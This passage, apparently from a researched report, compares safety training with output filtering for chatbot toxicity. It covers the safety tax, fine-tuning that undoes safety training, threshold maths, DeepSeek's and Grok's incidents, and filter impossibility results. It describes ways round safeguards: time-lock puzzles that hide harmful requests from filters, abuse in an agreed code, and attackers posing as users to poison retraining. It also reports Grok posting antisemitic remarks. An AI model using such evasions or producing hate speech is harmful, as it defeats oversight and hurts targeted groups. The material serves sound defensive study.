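The users' edits were corrections to the chatbot's replies. Training on them raised retention whether or not they were safe, so the overall pattern reflects both safety and better data. Two comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of moderation. Removing unsafe edits lowered retention by about 5.5% compared with training on all edits, and adding a filter to the chatbot trained on all edits raised it by about 5.4%.

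Both differences are uncertain because the paper gives no group sizes or margins of error. It also describes the filter as rejecting unsafe "user responses", which could mean the users' messages. But the chatbot's replies became safer, which suggests that the filter checked the replies. The team's claim that retention peaks at a safety score between 62.2% and 70.2% is too strong for a comparison of five chatbots that differ in training data as well as safety.

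All the researchers worked for Chai, which has a commercial interest in showing that moderation is good for business and in treating retention as a sign of a good experience. Retention is a poor measure of benefit because people may return to a chatbot that flatters them or that they have come to depend on, as Cheng and colleagues' experiment on flattery illustrates. A traveller who gets a booking corrected in one message has no reason to return. Retention also leaves out anyone harmed by what a user and a chatbot write together.

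### Costs in reasoning and general ability

Safety training can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety, a loss researchers call the safety tax. Sun and colleagues define it as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model, or zero if there is none. They measured it on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, using the same 7-billion-parameter model as for refusals. PPO and GRPO each used a single reward for safe responses.

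| Training | Average on five ability tests | Average on safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 65.5 | 44.0 |
| STAR-1 | 61.5 | 82.8 |
| PPO | 62.1 | 83.5 |
| GRPO | 61.8 | 78.7 |
| TARS | 63.5 | 73.0 |
| SAVeR² | 64.8 | 92.8 |

The losses range from under one point to four. On a model with twice as many parameters, all three rival reinforcement learning methods lost about one point, while STAR-1 lost nearly five. Small differences mean little because one of the five tests has only 30 questions, so a single answer on it moves the average by 0.7 points.

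SAVeR² limits the loss by changing the training step. For each step, the algorithm computes two gradients, which are the directions of change for the model's parameters: g_s for safety and g_r for reasoning. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

The result is at right angles to g_r, so a small enough safety step no longer lowers reasoning performance. Real steps are larger and can still lower it somewhat. Sun and colleagues say the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but their model's score on one programming test still fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

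Training a model to imitate refusals can do far more damage. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that another 7-billion-parameter model's average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on bare refusals. Rewriting the training examples to resemble the model's own output kept accuracy at 48.7%. This difference may help explain why reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own replies, causes smaller losses. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes another remedy, training only a small set of added parameters.

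Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word "inevitably" in its definition of the safety tax, whereas *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the loss depends on how developers train and test a model, and that they should measure safety and usefulness together. The losses range from almost nothing to 39 points, which supports the second view. The Qwen team's hybrid reward also fits this view, since it lowered scores in science but raised them on everyday requests. None of these experiments trained a model only to avoid insults. That task is easier, so the loss is probably smaller, but it has not been measured.

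An output filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so the chatbot can solve the same problems as before, but users don't see any correct answers that the filter blocks. If a filter wrongly blocked a random 1% of answers, a chatbot that is right 65.5% of the time would deliver a correct answer 64.8% of the time, the same as the SAVeR² model. In practice, the errors depend on the topic. A toxicity filter will hardly ever block a solution to an equation, so scores on standard ability tests would barely fall even if the filter withheld a large share of the chatbot's answers about harassment.

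## Using training and filtering together

A developer can train a chatbot against a toxicity classifier and also filter its replies, as DeepMind did with Sparrow. Companies that offer chatbots to the public typically use a filter in addition to training, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1.

### What each layer adds

A developer can change a filter in a day. If a new insult spreads among travelling football fans, the railway company can add it to its guard model's written policy the same afternoon. Teaching the chatbot to avoid the insult would take new practice replies, another training run and another round of tests. A filter also works on a rented chatbot that the company cannot train. It can log each decision so staff can look up what happened when a traveller complains, whereas training leaves no such record for individual replies.

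Training removes the need to check every reply, and its effects are stored in the model's weights. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the results of its training but not the filter, which runs on DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek advises other companies that host R1 to build a similar filter. The effects of training can also outlast the classifier used to produce them. A filter that calls Perspective will stop working once Jigsaw shuts the service down, but a chatbot trained on Perspective's scores will write as civilly as before.

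Combining two layers helps most when they fail on different replies. DeepMind's 2021 resampling experiment allows a rough test. Assuming every toxic prompt carried the same risk, the filter alone left 19% of the original toxicity per continuation, and cleaned training data alone left 27%. If the layers failed independently, together they would leave 27% of 19%, or about 5%. The measured figure is about 4%, so the layers overlapped little. A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on the filter's scores would probably show more overlap.

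### Setting the threshold after training

Detoxifying the chatbot lowers the classifier's precision, which affects where a developer should set the filter's threshold. The table uses the earlier example of a classifier that catches 80% of toxic replies and flags 1% of harmless ones, with the assumption that training cuts the share of toxic replies from 2% to 0.2%.

| Out of 10,000 replies | Before training | After training |
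|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies written | 200 | 20 |
| Toxic replies caught | 160 | 16 |
| Toxic replies that reach users | 40 | 4 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 98 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 14% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule:

odds that a flagged reply is toxic = (toxic replies / harmless replies) × (recall / false positive rate)

The second factor is 80 in both columns, but the first falls from 1/49 to 1/499, so the odds fall from 1.63 to 0.16. Users lose as many good replies as before, but the filter now blocks about six good replies for each toxic one it catches, up from 0.6.

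A threshold chosen before training is therefore usually too low afterwards. Suppose a reply scoring 0.5 originally had a 50% chance of being toxic. After training, a reply with that score has only a 9% chance, and it takes a score of about 0.91 to indicate a 50% chance. If the classifier catches half the toxic replies at that higher threshold and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 10 of each. Compared with the old threshold, users get 90 more harmless replies and six more toxic ones. That might be acceptable to the railway company but not to the makers of a homework helper for young children.

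A second check reduces this trade-off. If a slower, better model reviews the 116 flagged replies, confirms 90% of the toxic ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones, the system blocks 14 toxic replies and 10 harmless ones. That brings precision back to 59%, but the system misses one or two more toxic replies. The second model has an easier task than the first because a larger share of the replies it receives, 14%, are toxic. It can also use more compute on each reply because it reviews so few.

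All these figures assume that the classifier still catches 80% of toxic replies. It may catch fewer if its own score was the reward, because training mostly removes the toxic replies it detects. Suppose it detects only five of the 20 toxic replies that remain. Its recall is then 25%, and fewer than 5% of its flags are correct. In that case, a different classifier makes a better filter.

The developer also has to measure the error rates again on the trained chatbot's replies. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about two toxic ones, so human raters should read a larger share of the high-scoring replies, and the developer should weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

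### One-off and running costs

The extra training can take little computing time. When Cheruvu and colleagues trained a chatbot on partly toxic conversations, the full defence took 2.49 hours on two graphics cards, compared with 1.22 hours for ordinary training. Those times exclude writing the replacement replies. By contrast, DeepSeek puts the last stage of R1's training at 41,000 graphics-card hours, or $82,000 at $2 an hour in rent. That stage also covered reasoning and general helpfulness, so safety accounted for only part of the total.

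A filter has to run for as long as the chatbot does. If the railway chatbot writes 10,000 replies a day and a guard takes 36 milliseconds to check each finished reply, as SentGuard did, the checks take six minutes a day. Checking every token of 160-token replies would take between one and four hours a day at the speeds that Kavumba and colleagues measured for streaming guards. Those guards took 24% to 97% as long to make a decision as Llama 3 8B took to write one token, but only 2% to 10% as long as the 70-billion-parameter version took.

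Training also uses the classifier heavily, but only temporarily. One pass over the larger message set in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, with eight replies to each message, requires the guard to judge about 110,000 replies. The railway chatbot's filter would judge that many in 11 days. Training also reduces the extra work the filter creates. In the worked example, the system has to redraw or rewrite 116 replies out of 10,000 instead of 258.

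Training and filtering also differ in the maintenance they need. When the company switches to a new chatbot, it has to repeat the safety training or rely on the supplier's, but it can keep the filter and only needs to reset the threshold.

### Fine-tuning can undo the training

Companies often fine-tune a chatbot, which means training it further on a small set of their own examples. The railway company might use questions and answers about tickets. This can weaken a chatbot's defences even when the examples are harmless.

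Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested this with Dolly, a public set of 15,000 instructions and answers that contains no intentionally toxic text. They fine-tuned each model on Dolly for one pass, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Each model then continued 2,400 prompts, many chosen for severe toxicity, and a hate-speech classifier scored the results.

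| Model | Toxic outputs before the developer's instruction training | After it | After fine-tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |

Three of the four models lost most or all of the reduction in toxicity their developers had achieved, and Gemma 2B ended up more toxic than it began. Llama 2 hardly changed. Versions fine-tuned and published by other people were just as hard to predict. An "uncensored" Llama 2 variant wrote toxic text in 10% of cases, while a similar Gemma 2 variant did so in 0.8%. None of these models had been trained to avoid toxicity through a toxicity reward alone, so the results don't show how durable the effects of reinforcement learning are by themselves.

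Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two harmless data sets. They then gave the models 440 unsafe instructions, some asking for insults or threats. Both models complied substantially more often after fine-tuning on either set. When the models complied with requests for hate speech, Mistral's answers had higher Perspective scores than before fine-tuning, but Llama's scores changed little. Llama sometimes complied by writing something harmless, so more compliance does not always mean more toxic replies.

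Testing a chatbot after a single fine-tuning run is not enough, because chance affects the outcome. With the same data and settings, Llama complied with 73% of the instructions after one run and 82% after another.

The damage seems to come mainly from unfamiliar examples. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers in the data sets with Llama's own answers to the same questions, safety declined much less. So the railway company could have the chatbot rewrite its ticket examples before training on them, as long as someone checks the facts.

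Changing the chatbot does not alter an external filter, but the filter's threshold may no longer suit the new rate of toxic replies. Gemma 2 2B's rate rose tenfold after fine-tuning, the opposite of the change in the worked example. A developer who had raised the threshold after safety training would therefore need to lower it again.

### Adding layers one at a time

Cheruvu and colleagues also tested each part of their defence, Optimus, on training data whose toxic replies were toxic mainly in context, such as agreement with a hateful remark. The table compares these results with those for openly offensive data, with Llama 2 as the chatbot. It shows the share of replies to toxic messages that were themselves toxic.

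| Treatment of the exchanges flagged by the classifier | Openly offensive | Toxic in context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Removed from the training data | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Toxic reply replaced with a considerate one | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Replaced, then DPO | 1.2% | 3.2% |

DPO worked much less well without the replacements, leaving 30.9% of replies toxic on the data that was toxic in context. A layer's value therefore depends on which others are present, and a developer can't simply add up gains measured separately.

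The team also tested chatbots that developers retrain on recent conversations. Attackers can exploit this retraining by posing as users. After such an attack, a small chatbot gave toxic replies to 54.8% of toxic messages. An earlier filter on the training conversations reduced this to 18.1%, and Optimus to 0.6%. All these layers act during training, so the experiments don't show what an output filter would have added.

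### DeepSeek's filter

DeepSeek's own service adds a two-step filter to R1. After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and the reply to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven written standards. One of these forbids profanity, harsh criticism, mockery and biased language. DeepSeek-V3 returns an explanation of its assessment and the numbers of any standards the reply violates. The system then decides whether to retract the exchange.

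The keyword list keeps costs down because the large model reviews only a fraction of the conversations. However, the list can miss toxic replies. If a traveller politely asks about a refund and the chatbot answers with an insult, the traveller's message contains no keyword, so the large model doesn't review the reply.

DeepSeek reports that R1 averaged 95.0% on six safety tests with the filter and 85.9% without it. The entire difference comes from HarmBench, where R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without. R1 did poorly there largely because of requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, so the gain is weak evidence that the filter blocks insults. The evaluation also counted every automatic refusal as safe, whether or not the request called for one.

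Other services divide the layers between companies. Customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud get Microsoft's filter on top of OpenAI's safety training.

### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded with a filter, saying in a statement on 8 July that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). Either no such filter had been running or it had missed the posts. In the same statement, xAI also promised to improve the model's training.

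xAI later traced the failure to an update made late on 7 July. As quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company explained that the update had brought back outdated instructions, which affected Grok for 16 hours. These instructions led it to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying model. It removed them, restructured the system and began publishing Grok's instructions.

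Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, expected that a lasting fix would require retraining the model. In *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, a news story republished by Value the Markets, Ringer called filters and changes to the instructions "Band-Aids". Ringer assumed that the posts came from an early release of the next model, Grok 4, which xAI's explanation contradicts. But the argument partly holds even if xAI is right. Instructions to match other people's tone were enough to make the model write hate speech, so its training had not made it civil under all instructions. Removing those instructions stopped that particular failure, and a working filter could have kept the posts off X in the meantime.

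### Limits that no filter can overcome

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some harmful text can escape every practical filter, as Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. For filters on users' messages, the proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle. A language model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and obeys the request, but a much faster filter cannot distinguish the message from a harmless one.

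Their result for output filters is broader in one respect, because it covers filters that run longer than the language model. They show that for any language model, another could exist whose outputs are harmful by some standard but indistinguishable from the first model's to any efficient filter. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot guarantee its safety.

The theorems prove that such models and messages can exist, not that they are common, and Ball and colleagues concede that their examples are contrived. They also note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in the text. Most toxicity is easy to recognise, because an insult has to be understood to offend. The exceptions are remarks that hurt only people who know the history behind them, and abuse in a code that the user and the chatbot have agreed on. A filter fails on these because it lacks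 information, and more computing time would not help.

Training usually makes toxic replies rarer but not impossible. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that a filter with limited computing time will not necessarily remove the rest. In their experiments with several models, harmful output fell as the filters examined more candidate replies, then levelled off above zero. They used keywords to identify harmful output, so the exact levels mean little, but imperfect classifiers would produce the same pattern. In the worked example, training and filtering together let through four toxic replies in 10,000, or 400 a day for a chatbot that writes a million replies a day.
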